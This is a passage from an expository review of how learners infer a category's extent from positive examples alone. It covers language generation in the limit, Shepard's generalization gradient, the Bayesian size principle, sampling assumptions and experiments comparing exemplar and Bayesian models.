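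Positive examples can also justify extrapolation without limit. Suppose the learner knows that the Daxes are the multiples of some whole number. After it sees sizes 12 and 18, four candidates remain, the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and 6. It guesses the multiples of 6, the smallest of these sets. If a Dax of size 20 turns up, it switches to the multiples of 2. The guess can change only finitely often, and the final guess is right even about sizes in the millions. Each size belongs to only finitely many of the possible sets; size 12, for example, belongs to six. The family therefore meets a condition of Angluin's that is sufficient by itself and easier to check than telltales.

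A learner can't always follow the cautious policy of guessing the smallest set that fits the examples. Lange and colleagues describe a family of sets that a program can identify only if it may drop guesses that no example has contradicted. They conclude that some learners can't avoid guessing too large a set along the way.

### Producing members without finding the boundary

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's stream of examples but gave the learner an easier task. After each example, it has to name one new item instead of identifying the whole set. It succeeds if, from some point on, every item it names is a member of the set that has not yet appeared. It gets no feedback on whether its items are correct. The learner knows that the true set is on a possibly infinite list of candidates, and it can check whether a given item belongs to a given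 candidate. Every candidate has to be infinite, since otherwise the learner could run out of new members to name. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm succeeds for every such list.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows how this is possible. Suppose a category of whole-number temperatures contains either every temperature from −*n* degrees upward, for some *n* of at least 1, or all temperatures. Gold's argument applies, so no learner can identify every set in this family. But a learner can produce valid members from the first example on, without knowing how far down the category goes, by naming a temperature higher than any it has seen.

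In this example, some unseen items belong to every candidate category that fits the known examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call the set of all such items the closure of the examples and compare it to the convex hull, the intersection of all convex sets containing a given set of points. So if a category is convex, interpolating between known members produces new ones even when the boundary is unknown.

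However, the closure may contain no new items. Suppose each candidate is a sequence with equal steps, plus any finite set of stray numbers. However many examples a learner has seen, all of them might be strays, so no unseen number is certain to belong. Now suppose the true set is 10, 20, 30 and so on, plus the strays 4 and 15. A learner can guess the next number by taking the two largest numbers seen so far and adding their difference to the larger. After 4 and 15 it guesses 26, which is wrong. After also seeing 20 and 50 it guesses 80, which is right. From then on the two largest numbers are always multiples of 10, so it makes no more mistakes, but it can never be sure that neither of them is a stray.

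The general algorithm searches for a candidate small enough to be safe. After *t* examples, it takes the first *t* candidates on the list and removes those that the examples contradict. A remaining candidate is "critical" if it lies inside every remaining candidate earlier on the list. The algorithm selects the last critical candidate and outputs an unseen member of it.

To see why this works, suppose the true set is number *z* on the list. Any earlier candidate that lacks a member of the true set is ruled out when that member appears. There are only finitely many earlier candidates, so eventually all those that remain contain the whole true set. From then on, the true set is critical. Any critical candidate further down the list is a subset of it, so whichever one the algorithm picks has only valid members.

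In the temperature example, suppose the true set is "every temperature" and the list begins with it, followed by "from −1 upward", "from −2 upward" and so on. If −7 is the lowest temperature so far, the last critical candidate is "from −7 upward", once the algorithm has looked far enough down the list. When −12 appears, the algorithm moves to "from −12 upward". It never settles on the true set, but every temperature it names belongs to that set.

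### Validity against breadth

The algorithm achieves validity by working from small sets, and on some lists the sets keep getting smaller. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare its early errors to hallucination in language models and its later narrowness to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. They left open whether a learner could avoid both.

Kalavasis and colleagues showed that examples alone usually aren't enough for breadth in its strictest sense, which requires that a generator's possible outputs eventually be exactly the unseen members of the true set. Suppose a generator met this requirement and we could check whether any given item was among its possible outputs. We could then add the examples to those outputs, compare the result with each candidate set over a longer and longer stretch of items, and guess the first candidate that matched. This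 would eventually identify the true set, so no generator that meets both conditions exists for a family of sets that a learner can't identify from examples. The result covers programs that write text one token at a time, as language models do. If the generator must also eventually stop changing, letting it miss finitely many members doesn't help. With negative examples, though, a learner can achieve full breadth for any list of candidates.

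Breadth can also come in degrees. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei began to measure it by density in 2025, as *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) recounts. They rank the members of the true set, ask what share of the first *n* the generator ever produces, and take the lowest level to which this share keeps returning as *n* grows. They showed that a generator can always guarantee a density of one half while eventually producing only members of the set. No higher guarantee is possible in general, because the stream of examples can use up members as fast as the generator does. If the set is the whole numbers, the stream can show 1, leave 2 to the generator, show 3, and so on.

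*Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) calls this guarantee "essentially perfect breadth" because it is the best possible, although it allows a generator to miss half of the members. The guarantee doesn't contradict the result of Kalavasis and colleagues, because density counts everything a generator produces over an endless run, whereas they required its range to match the true set from some finite point on. A generator can therefore cover half of a category over time without its range ever matching the whole category.

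A generator can also cover a good share of a category overall and still leave long gaps. Suppose it skips 10 members in a row near the 100th, 100 near the 10,000th and 1,000 near the millionth. The gaps grow without limit, but they make up a shrinking share of the ranking, so they barely lower the density. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, use a stricter measure that requires good coverage in every sufficiently large region. By this measure, the best possible guarantee depends on the family. When the items lie along a line, it can be any value from zero to one half, and a single generator can achieve the best value for every candidate at once.

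With two or more features, a generator that does as well as possible if one candidate is true may have to do worse if another is. Someone then has to decide which candidates matter more, because the examples don't settle it. Some of the difficulty is purely geometric, since long, thin boxes in the feature space may contain very few members. Coverage in such boxes can fall to zero even when the generator is given the true set. Kleinberg and Wei exclude boxes with too few members for their volume, and can then guarantee coverage of almost one half for a large class of candidates.

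### Who chooses the item

When the list of candidates is finite, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove the stronger result that a number of examples fixed in advance is enough for a learner to produce valid new members from then on. No fixed number guarantees that the learner can identify the correct candidate, even when there are only two. If Daxes come either in every whole size or only in even sizes, a million even-sized examples would not show which is true, but the learner could still produce valid new members by naming more even sizes.

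The guarantee no longer holds when someone else chooses what kind of item the learner must produce. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show this with strings of letters, but colored Daxes can illustrate it too. Suppose red Daxes come in every whole size, while blue ones come either only in odd sizes or only in even sizes. A learner that has seen only red Daxes can name new red ones forever, but if asked for a blue one, it has to guess the size, however many red ones it has seen.

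Producing new items that are sure to belong to a category therefore requires less than knowing its boundary. A generator can produce only items that every remaining hypothesis includes, but a classifier must judge any item it is given. For instance, a doctor can't choose the next patient's hormone level, which may fall between the highest level known to be healthy and the lowest known to be unhealthy.

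## How can a learner judge a category's reach from members alone?

A doctor who sees such a reading can't prove that it is healthy, but can estimate how likely it is to be. The estimate depends on assumptions about how plausible each possible extension of the category was beforehand and how someone picked the examples. The examples themselves don't supply these assumptions. With both, a learner who has seen only members can estimate where the category probably ends, but can't be certain.

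### A gradient from a single example

In *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, Shepard (1987) considered a learner that has found one item with an important consequence, such as a robin that eats a worm and finds it good. Shepard assumed that all the items with this consequence fill a connected region of the feature space. The robin knows that the region contains its worm, but not where the region lies or how large it is. Most of the regions that contain this worm also contain a worm that looks almost the same, but only the large ones contain a very different worm.

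With a single feature, a region is an unbroken range of some length *s*. A range that contains the known item can have its lower end anywhere within a stretch of length *s*. For a part of that stretch, of length *s* − *d*, the range also contains a new item at distance *d*. If the learner knew *s*, the probability that the new item belongs would therefore be 1 − *d*/*s*, a straight line that falls to zero at distance *s*. Since it doesn't know *s*, it averages over all lengths, weighting each by its prior plausibility *p*(*s*):

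*g*(*d*) = ∫ (*s* − *d*) *p*(*s*) d*s* / ∫ *s* *p*(*s*) d*s*,

where the upper integral runs over lengths greater than *d* and the lower one over all lengths. The curve *g* is a generalization gradient: it shows how willingness to call an item a member falls with distance from the known one. If the learner knows only that ranges have an average length σ, the least committal choice is to make *p*(*s*) proportional to *e*^(−*s*/σ), and the integrals then give

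*g*(*d*) = *e*^(−*d*/σ).

Suppose the learner has seen one Dax, of size 3, and expects ranges about 2 units long. An object of size 4 is then a Dax with probability 0.61, and one of size 6 with probability 0.22.

Other priors give similar curves. Each possible length contributes a straight line, and an average of lines that reach zero at different distances can only get flatter as distance grows. In *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, Shepard and Kannappan restate that the gradient is roughly exponential for any reasonable prior and exactly exponential for the prior with the fewest built-in assumptions. They also built a small network in which each hidden unit stands for one possible region, and units for wider regions receive weaker signals. After training on one item, the network's response to other items fell off exponentially, so an animal could generalize this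 way without calculating integrals.

Shepard measured distance in a "psychological space", built with a statistical method that places items close together if people or animals tend to treat them alike. The only assumption is that generalization falls with distance, so the shape of the curve comes from the data. In people and other animals, that shape was close to exponential. Most of the early evidence came from simple stimuli such as tones and color patches. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in 605,019 human judgments about natural images, and Ken Cheng found it in honeybees searching for sugar water.

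The curve is better established than Shepard's explanation of it. Chris Sims derived it in 2018 from the assumption that perception uses a limited capacity efficiently. Steven Frank derived it the same year from the requirement that shifting or stretching the perceptual scale make no difference. An exponential gradient is therefore weak evidence that a learner averages over possible regions. Stronger evidence would have to come from what happens when the learner sees more examples.

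### The size principle

In 2001 Tenenbaum and Griffiths extended Shepard's account to several examples and to categories that needn't be regions of a space at all. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses and gives each hypothesis *h* a prior probability *p*(*h*). After it sees examples *X* = *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

*p*(*h* | *X*) = *p*(*X* | *h*) *p*(*h*) / Σ *p*(*X* | *h*′) *p*(*h*′).

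The sum runs over all the hypotheses and makes the results add up to 1. The likelihood, *p*(*X* | *h*), is the probability of getting these examples if *h* is the true extension. To judge a new item *y*, the learner adds up the updated probabilities of every hypothesis that contains it:

*p*(*y* belongs | *X*) = Σ *p*(*h* | *X*), over all *h* that contain *y*.

Unlike the hypotheses in Mitchell's version space, those that survive here have weights, which depend on the likelihood as well as on the prior.

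Suppose someone draws the examples at random from the category itself, with every member equally likely each time. This assumption is called strong sampling. If *h* has |*h*| members, the chance of drawing any particular one is 1/|*h*|, and *n* independent draws multiply:

*p*(*X* | *h*) = 1/|*h*|ⁿ if *h* contains all the examples, and 0 if it doesn't.

When two hypotheses both fit *n* examples, the likelihood of the smaller one, *h*₁, is (|*h*₂|/|*h*₁|)ⁿ times that of the larger one, *h*₂. The smaller hypothesis's advantage therefore grows with every further example that fits both, which is known as the size principle. If the larger category were the true one, each example could have fallen outside the smaller one, so the more examples there are, the less likely it is that all of them would fall inside it by chance.

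Under weak sampling, someone picks items without regard to the category and labels them afterwards. The likelihood is then the same for every hypothesis that fits the examples, so examples can rule hypotheses out but can't change the relative probabilities of those that remain. Shepard's original account assumed weak sampling. With only one example, the sampling assumption hardly affects the shape of the generalization gradient.

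### The number game

Tenenbaum tested these ideas with a game that researchers have since given to language models. The game has a hidden rule about the whole numbers from 1 to 100. A computer shows the player a few numbers drawn at random from those that satisfy the rule, and the player judges which other numbers satisfy it.

Suppose the computer shows 60, 80, 10 and 30. Both "multiples of ten" and "even numbers" fit. Up to 100, there are 10 multiples of ten and 50 even numbers, so each example favors "multiples of ten" by 5 to 1, and the four together favor it by 5⁴, or 625 to 1, before taking priors into account. If the rule were "even numbers", all four examples would be unlikely to end in zero.

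To see how the averaging works, add "any number at all" as a third hypothesis and give all three the same prior. The probability that a new number satisfies the rule is then:

| New number | Strong sampling, after 60 | Strong sampling, after 60, 80, 10, 30 | Weak sampling, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 22 | 0.23 | 0.0017 | 0.67 |
| 23 | 0.08 | 0.0001 | 0.33 |

Under weak sampling, the three extra examples make no difference, because they rule nothing out. Under strong sampling, they turn a vague preference into a nearly definite rule. They also show that a small hypothesis can extend beyond the range of the examples. The number 90 is certain to belong even though it lies outside that range, while 22 almost certainly doesn't belong even though it lies well inside it. If the same four numbers were healthy hormone levels, the doctor would consider unbroken ranges instead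 of arithmetical rules, and would be more confident that 22 is healthy than that 90 is.

People's answers followed this pattern in *Bayesian concept learning* (Murphy, 2006), a summary of Tenenbaum's doctoral thesis that shows their judgments beside the model's. After seeing 60 alone, people spread their guesses over many numbers that resembled it in some way. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, they accepted multiples of ten and little else. Likewise, after 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted little besides powers of two. Those examples favor "powers of two", which has only six members up to 100, over "even numbers" by almost 5,000 to 1. After 60, 52, 57 and 55, which fit no simple rule, people accepted nearby numbers and were less willing to accept numbers farther away.

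A single procedure therefore produced both rule-like and similarity-like answers. But Tenenbaum supplied the model's hypotheses, which were 40 mathematical rules and all 5,050 unbroken ranges between 1 and 100, and derived this set from data on how people judge the similarity of numbers. Tenenbaum also assigned two thirds of the prior probability to the mathematical rules by hand. The good fit thus supports the way the model combines hypotheses more than it explains why people consider those hypotheses.

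The prior also has to counteract hypotheses that fit the examples too closely. "Multiples of ten except 20 and 70" has only eight members, so after the same four examples its likelihood is (10/8)⁴, or 2.4, times that of "multiples of ten". People ignore this hypothesis because it seems contrived, but it gets little weight in the model only if its prior is low enough. If forty random draws included no 20 and no 70, the ratio would be about 7,500 to 1, and a sensible learner would begin to suspect that the category really does exclude the two numbers. Under strong sampling, an item's absence from the examples can be evidence that it is outside the category.

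### How far past the last example?

Now let the hypotheses be unbroken ranges on a line without ends, and let *n* examples span a distance *r*. The learner has no idea of the scale, so it uses a scale-free prior, with *p*(*s*) proportional to 1/*s*. This makes a length between 1 and 2 as likely as one between 10 and 20. A range of length *s* that covers all the examples can have its lower end anywhere within a stretch of length *s* − *r*. Multiplying this by the prior 1/*s* and the likelihood 1/*s*ⁿ, and adding up over all lengths from *r* upward, gives the total weight of the ranges that fit:

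*W*(*r*) = ∫ (*s* − *r*)/*s*ⁿ⁺¹ d*s* = *r*^(1−*n*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

If a range also contains a new item at distance *d* beyond the last example, it must cover a span of *r* + *d*. The total weight of such ranges is *W*(*r* + *d*). Dividing one weight by the other cancels the factor *n*(*n* − 1) and leaves

*p*(the new item belongs) = (*r*/(*r* + *d*))^(*n*−1).

The formula needs at least two different examples, since a single one has no span. Suppose the hormone levels of healthy patients run from 38 to 60, so that *r* is 22, and the next patient's level is 70, so that *d* is 10. With four healthy patients, the probability that the new level is healthy is 0.32. With twelve healthy patients spanning the same range, it is 0.016.

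For the Daxes of sizes 2, 3 and 5, the span is 3. The probability that an object of size 6 is a Dax is (3/4)², or 0.56, and for an object of size 50 it is (3/48)², or 0.004. These numbers match the intuition that an object of size 6 might be a Dax and one of size 50 is very unlikely to be. A thousand more Daxes between sizes 2 and 5 wouldn't rule out a Dax of size 6, but under strong sampling they would make it extremely improbable.

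The spread of the examples matters as well as their number. If three Daxes span 3 units, an item 1.24 units past the largest has an even chance of being a Dax. If they span 6 units, that distance doubles to 2.48 units. With two features and independent priors, the learner calculates a probability for each feature and multiplies them. So if the known Daxes vary widely in size and hardly at all in weight, the learner will extend the category much further in size than in weight.

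Tenenbaum's *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning* tested both effects with six people. Each trial showed between 2 and 50 dots, which stood for healthy combinations of insulin and cholesterol. The participants knew that the dots were random examples from a hidden rectangle, and drew their best guess at it. Over 216 trials each, they extended the rectangle further beyond the dots when the dots were more spread out, and less far when there were more dots. A learner that always picks the smallest rectangle would never have gone beyond the dots, and one that assumed weak sampling would have gone the same distance every time.

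The scale-free prior predicted the direction of both effects but not the shape of the curve when there were few dots, probably because the screen's fixed size gave people an idea of the scale. A prior with an expected side of 5 units, on a screen 24 units wide, fitted the averages closely. However, the experiment had only six participants, and the instructions told them to assume strong sampling. It shows that people can use the size principle when they know it applies, but it did not test what they assume without such instructions.

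### Which sampling assumption do people make?

The size principle is reliable only if its assumption about sampling is true. According to Angluin's result, random examples aren't enough for a learner that doesn't know how likely each member is to appear. Strong sampling fills this gap by assuming that every member is equally likely. If that is false, the learner becomes confident too quickly.

*Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization* (Navarro, Dry and Lee, 2012) illustrates the danger with someone learning how strong beer is. The first four beers are two bottles of Victoria Bitter at 4.6 percent alcohol, a Tooheys New at 4.6 and a Coopers Pale Ale at 4.5. Their span is 0.1, so the formula above gives a beer of 8.5 percent a probability of (0.1/4)³, or 1 in 64,000, even though the Belgian beer Duvel is that strong. The four bottles are all Australian, and two are the same product,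 so they provide much less information than four independent draws.

A cautious learner might therefore treat only some examples as random draws from the category. Navarro and colleagues express this with a number θ between 0 and 1. The likelihood of an example that fits *h* becomes

(1 − θ)/|𝒳| + θ/|*h*|,

where |𝒳| is the size of the whole range of possible items. Setting θ to 1 gives strong sampling, and setting it to 0 gives weak sampling. A single gradient can't reveal a person's θ, because a steep gradient may also come from a prior belief that the category is small. The researchers therefore looked at how each person's gradient changed as examples accumulated.

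In the first experiment, 22 students answered questions such as which temperatures a bacterium could survive. They saw a few temperatures at which it did, rated 24 others, and did so again after each of two additions to the sample. When the new examples did not extend the range on a given side, ratings beyond the outermost example on that side fell by only 2.3 percentage points on average, and they fell for 17 of the 22 students. In the second experiment, with 20 people, these ratings fell by 3.0 points.

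Full strong sampling would usually produce more than this. In the hormone example, going from five patients to ten cuts the probability from 0.22 to 0.03. The comparison is rough, because the experiments used scales with ends and asked about many remote items that already had low ratings. But the estimates of θ, which take this into account, were also low, typically around 0.2. They varied widely between people, with some near 0 and others near 1, and averaging people's answers would have hidden this variation.

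The second experiment also varied the story. Some participants read that a helpful local guide had given them tasty fruit, which suggests strong sampling, and others read that they had gathered the fruit more or less at random. The story had no detectable effect on θ, and Navarro and colleagues suspect that the stories were too subtle. The pattern of examples did seem to matter. θ was higher when the sample grew from one to three to five than when it grew from three to five to ten, although in the second experiment this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. As long as θ isn't zero and the examples really do come from the category, a learner with a low θ still reaches the right limit, but needs more examples to get there.

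### Three Dalmatians

Children learning words face the same problem. A parent who points at a Dalmatian and says "dog" might mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals, and rarely points out things that aren't dogs. In 2007 Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum taught made-up words to adults and preschool children, using either one example or three. After seeing one Dalmatian called a "fep", people often extended the word to other dogs. After seeing three, they mostly applied it only to Dalmatians. If "fep" meant any dog, three Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence. When the three examples were different breeds, people extended the word to dogs in general, and when they were different kinds of animal, to animals in general.

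The size principle predicts this narrowing. Exemplar models don't easily predict it, because each new Dalmatian increases every other dog's summed similarity to the known examples. Hendrickson and colleagues describe a wider disagreement between exemplar models and models that use the size principle.

In a second study from the same year, Xu and Tenenbaum kept the examples the same and changed who picked them. When a teacher who knew the word chose all three, adults and children interpreted the word narrowly. When the learners chose the second and third examples themselves and the teacher only confirmed them, they interpreted it more broadly. Learners' own choices reflect their guess about the category rather than the category itself, so weak sampling was the right assumption, and people seem to have taken this into account. This study gives more direct evidence of sensitivity to sampling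 than the fruit stories, which people only read.

In 2011 John Spencer and colleagues questioned the explanation. Xu and Tenenbaum had shown the three examples side by side. When Spencer's group showed them one after another, the narrowing disappeared, even with six examples instead of three. This was a serious problem for the size principle, which depends on the number of examples and not on when they appear. They concluded that the effect came from attention, memory and visual comparison, since the spots shared by three Dalmatians are hard to miss when the dogs are lined up on a table.

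Molly Lewis and Michael Frank tried to settle the matter in 2018 with twelve experiments and 600 participants. They reproduced both sets of results and traced the difference to the order of the trials. The narrowing occurred whether the examples appeared together or one by one, but it depended on whether people saw the single-example trials before the three-example ones, as they had in Xu and Tenenbaum's study. This finding removes the strongest objection to the size principle but also weakens the original evidence for it. Someone who sees one Dalmatian and later sees three may wonder why the experimenter is now showing more, and take that as a hint. This is reasoning about how the examples were chosen, as strong sampling requires, but it makes the strength of the effect depend on the whole session, not only on the three examples.

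### What counts as a small category?

Evidence for the size principle also comes from judgments of similarity. If people call two things similar because they probably belong to the same categories, features that few things share should count more than common ones. Tenenbaum and Griffiths tested this on similarity judgments for the digits 0 to 9. A statistical analysis sorted the digits into eight overlapping clusters, such as "powers of two" and "odd numbers", and gave each a weight. Larger clusters tended to have lower weights, with a correlation of −0.83, but this test used only eight clusters. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, by Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths, introduces a more direct test and reports support across a varied collection of datasets.

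Tenenbaum and Griffiths also presented their model as a unification of two long-standing rival accounts of similarity. Shepard's treats similarity as closeness in a space. Amos Tversky's counts the features that two things share and subtracts those that only one of them has. Tversky had found that similarity can depend on direction. For example, people judge Tel Aviv to be more similar to New York than New York is to Tel Aviv. A distance is the same in both directions, but the probability that a category containing *x* also contains *y* can differ from the probability that one containing *y* also contains *x*, which allows the model to accommodate this asymmetry.

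The psychologist Dedre Gentner objected that the model predicts an asymmetry in the opposite direction from the usual one. When something is compared with New York, New York's distinctive features usually count for less, but in the model they are the only distinctive features that count.

The philosopher Nina Poth accepts that the model links the exponential gradient to the asymmetry, since both follow from the same rules of probability, but argues that this unifies two effects, not two accounts of similarity. The model doesn't specify what a concept is or how to measure its size, and a learner has to settle both before calculating anything. A learner can't count every past and future mushroom, for example, so Poth suggests that distances between the known examples can stand in for the count. Similarity would then be part of the Bayesian explanation instead of something it replaces. Xu and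 Tenenbaum's model supports this point, because it measured the size of a possible word meaning by how much its members differ from one another.

The choice of scale can matter more than any of the examples. If the learner of the three Daxes thinks in ratios and applies the same formula to the logarithms of the sizes, the probability rises from 0.56 to 0.70 for an object of size 6, and from 0.004 to 0.08 for one of size 50. Shepard's answer to this problem was that natural selection has shaped psychological space so that the regions that matter are not systematically stretched in any direction or place. That is a reason to trust a robin's sense of color when it chooses worms, but it gives less support to a doctor deciding whether to record a new hormone on an ordinary or a logarithmic scale.

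## Why do more examples widen a category in one task and narrow it in another?

Suppose a learner sees four Daxes and then eight more, all within the same range of sizes. If they are a random sample of the category, the size principle implies that the learner should become less willing to accept objects beyond that range. But when people learn Daxes and Wugs together, extra Daxes usually lead them to call more of the objects between the two categories Daxes. Hendrickson and colleagues found this difference across decades of earlier experiments, which differed in so many other ways that the cause was unclear. They also showed that the standard model of each task makes the wrong prediction for the other.

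### Adding up similarities

For two-category tasks, that model is the generalized context model, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky introduced in 1986. It is an exemplar model, so it assumes that the learner stores every labeled example and compares each new item with all of them. The similarity between a new item *y* and a stored example *x* falls exponentially with the distance *d* between them:

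*s*(*x*, *y*) = *e*^(−λ*d*).

This is Shepard's generalization gradient, applied to each example separately. The number λ sets how steep the gradient is. If λ is 0.1, an example 10 units away has a similarity of 0.37, and one 20 units away has a similarity of 0.14. The learner adds up the similarities to all the stored members of each category, which gives a sum *S*(A) for category A and *S*(B) for category B. It then chooses between the categories in proportion to these sums:

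*P*(A) = *S*(A) / (*S*(A) + *S*(B)).

If *S*(A) is 3 and *S*(B) is 1, the learner answers "A" three times out of four. The model adds similarities instead of averaging them, so every further example of A raises *S*(A), even one identical to an example the learner already has.

A simplified case shows how far this moves the boundary. Suppose that A has *m* examples, all at point *a*, and that B has *n* examples, all at a higher point *b*. The boundary is where the two sums are equal:

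*m* *e*^(−λ(*y* − *a*)) = *n* *e*^(−λ(*b* − *y*)).

Taking logarithms and solving for *y* gives

*y* = (*a* + *b*)/2 + ln(*m*/*n*)/(2λ).

When A and B have equal numbers of examples, the boundary between them is at the midpoint. If A has three times as many examples as B and λ is 0.1, the boundary moves 5.5 units toward B, and the learner assigns an item at the old midpoint to A 75 percent of the time. A steeper gradient makes the shift smaller (1.1 units if λ is 0.5), but the boundary always moves toward B. Hendrickson and colleagues point out that most other models of categorization also predict widening or no change.

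A one-category task has no second sum for comparison. Nosofsky faced a similar problem in 1991 when he adapted the model to memory experiments in which people decide whether an item was on a list. In the adapted model, the learner compares the sum *S* with a fixed threshold φ and accepts the item with probability *S*/(*S* + φ). In the simplified case, tripling the number of examples moves the point of 50 percent acceptance outward by ln(3)/λ, or 11 units if λ is 0.1. This is twice the shift in the two-category task, because moving outward no longer also increases similarity to examples of B. The adapted model therefore predicts widening here too.

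### Four examples or twelve

Hendrickson and colleagues tested both tasks with the same materials. Each item was a rectangle with a vertical line inside it, and only the line's position or height varied, measured as a percentage of the rectangle's width or height. The examples of category A ran from 21% to 43%. Some participants saw four of them and others saw twelve, but both sets included the two ends, so the extra examples didn't extend the range. In Experiment 1, participants also saw four examples of category B, which ran from 73% to 87%. In Experiment 2, they saw only category A. All the examples stayed on the screen during the test to minimize the effect of memory. Some participants chose a category for each item, or answered yes or no in Experiment 2, while others rated how likely the item was to belong to A.

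To apply the Bayesian model to two categories, the researchers estimated each category's range separately and then compared the results, taking into account how common each category seemed. Suppose an item is at 55, 12 units above the highest A and 18 below the lowest B. With four examples of each category, the interval formula used earlier for hormone levels gives a 27 percent chance that A extends to the item and an 8 percent chance that B does, so the model's probability of choosing A is 0.76. With twelve examples of A, the chance that A extends that far drops below 1 percent, and the probability of choosing A falls to 0.21, even though A now seems more than twice as common as B. The Bayesian model therefore predicts narrowing in both tasks, whereas the generalized context model predicts widening in both.

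The table shows the results for items between 45 and 70. A Bayes factor above 1 means the answers supported a statistical model in which the number of examples mattered over one in which only the item's position mattered.

| Task | Response | Change from 4 to 12 examples of A | 95% interval | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two categories (382 people) | Choice of A or B | +7.4 points | +2.5 to +12.5 | 7.6 |
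| Two categories | Rating of A | +2.0 points | −3.3 to +7.2 | 0.17 |
| One category (300 people) | Yes or no | −13.3 points | −22.7 to −4.2 | 12.9 |
| One category | Rating of A | −12.4 points | −21.0 to −3.9 | 14.0 |

Each model correctly predicted the results of its own task but not those of the other. Earlier experiments had usually used forced choices with two categories and ratings with one, so the type of response might have explained the difference. The one-category results rule this out, because the category narrowed by nearly the same amount with both types of response.

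The widening in the two-category task is less certain because it appeared only when people had to choose between A and B. Someone who thinks an item at 60 belongs to neither category must still pick one, and extra examples can make A the better bet without making that person think the category is any larger. Ratings of A alone showed no reliable change. The widening is therefore good evidence about where people divide A from B, but weak evidence about how far they think A extends. A "none of the above" option, which Hendrickson and colleagues mention as important in this kind of task, would help separate these two questions.

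The researchers left out anyone who rejected at least a fifth of the items inside A's known range, which removed 94 people from Experiment 1 and 109 from Experiment 2. The results on how far people extrapolated therefore cover only those who were willing to interpolate.

### How strong were the effects?

The narrowing was clear, but much weaker than strong sampling predicts. Under the size principle, each example doubles a range's advantage over a range twice as long, so eight more examples multiply that advantage by 2⁸, or 256. Averaged over the six test positions from 45 to 70, the interval formula gives a 31 percent chance of membership after four examples and 7 percent after twelve. That is a drop of 24 points, whereas people's acceptance rate fell by only 13.

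This comparison is approximate, because the formula assumes a particular prior and a line without ends, while the line inside the rectangle could move only a limited distance. But the result agrees with the earlier estimates from bacteria and fruit, where most people treated only some of the examples as random draws from the category. An average drop of 13 points could also mean that some people narrowed the category sharply and others hardly at all.

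The generalized context model can match the size of the widening. For the examples in Experiment 1, a λ of 0.18 gives an average rise of about 7 points, close to the 7.4 that people showed, while a λ of 0.1 gives about 15. This match is only weak evidence for the model, because λ can be adjusted to fit. The model also correctly predicts the direction of the change, which is stronger evidence because that prediction doesn't depend on λ.

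### Random objects or a helpful teacher

People may also assume strong sampling in the task that shows only members of A, and weak sampling in the task that shows both categories. Under weak sampling, the extra examples suggest that A is common but don't narrow the category.

Experiment 3 tested this with 298 people, all of whom chose between the two categories. One group of 96 saw four examples of each. Another group of 103 saw twelve examples of A and four of B, and read that the experimenters were selecting sixteen objects at random from their catalogue. The remaining 99 saw the same sixteen objects, but read that a helpful teacher had chosen eight of the A examples from a catalogue of that category alone. For this group, the larger number of A examples was therefore not evidence that A was more common.

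The group with the random story assigned more of the in-between items to A than the group with four examples did, with strong evidence for a difference (Bayes factor 190). The group with the helpful teacher answered much like the group with four examples, and the analysis favored no difference by about 9 to 1. The random-story and helpful-teacher groups saw identical examples, yet they also differed from each other (Bayes factor 7.2). So more examples widen a category only if people believe that the number reflects how common the category is, or at least have no reason to think otherwise.

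This is a problem for the generalized context model, because its sums are the same whatever story comes with the examples. But the results don't fit strong sampling either. A teacher who picks examples from the category is a clear case of strong sampling, so the extra examples should have narrowed A, and they didn't. Hendrickson and colleagues suggest that the story may have been too weak to overcome the impression of weak sampling, since the test items appeared in the same way for every group. The extra examples may also have had narrowing and widening effects that canceled out. Both explanations are consistent with an unchanged average, so we can't tell from it which is right.

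### Can either model be repaired?

One way to adjust the generalized context model is to let the threshold φ rise in proportion to the number of examples, as Nosofsky and colleagues did for memory experiments in 2011. In the simplified case, *n* examples then give an acceptance probability of

*n* *e*^(−λ*d*) / (*n* *e*^(−λ*d*) + *n* *k*) = *e*^(−λ*d*) / (*e*^(−λ*d*) + *k*),

where *k* is the threshold per example. The number of examples cancels out, so the category neither widens nor narrows. To produce narrowing, λ has to increase as well. Hendrickson and colleagues think this is reasonable, because a learner with many closely spaced examples has less need to generalize widely from any one of them. But they know of no reason why λ should increase when people learn one category and not when they learn two.

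The Bayesian model can fit both tasks if it assumes strong sampling for one category and weak sampling for two. In the two-category task, if the learner also considers how common each category is, increasing the examples of A from 4 to 12 while B stays at 4 raises the odds that an item belongs to A by a factor of 2.6, so an even chance becomes a 72 percent chance. If the learner ignores how common the categories are, which is more natural if a helpful teacher chose the examples, the extra examples don't change the odds.

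However, the model doesn't explain why the assumption should change with the number of categories. Strong sampling can also occur with two categories. In a soccer match, for example, the league chooses the two teams first, and the players come from those teams. But when someone guesses the colors of passing cars, the cars arrive regardless of their color. A participant could reasonably compare the experiment to either situation. Hendrickson and colleagues conclude that a full model would have to infer how the examples were chosen as well as what the category is. They don't provide such a model, and they regard their own adjustments as post hoc.

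### An object between a quarter and a pizza

So far the number of examples has changed while the known range of A stayed the same, but the spread of the examples matters too. In 1989 Lance Rips asked people about objects halfway between two familiar categories. *Category variability effect in category learning with auditory stimuli* (Yang and Wu, 2014) gives the example of a round object three inches across, between a quarter and a pizza in size. People judged such an object to be more similar to a quarter, but more likely to be a pizza because pizzas vary a lot in size and quarters don't.

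Some of this knowledge probably came from outside the experiment, since anyone who uses coins knows that they come in fixed sizes. Stewart and Chater (2002) also note in *The Effect of Category Variability in Perceptual Categorization* that when Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated the study in 1994, similarity and category judgments diverged only if people had to explain their decisions aloud. Later researchers therefore used made-up categories, where the examples are the main evidence of how much members vary.

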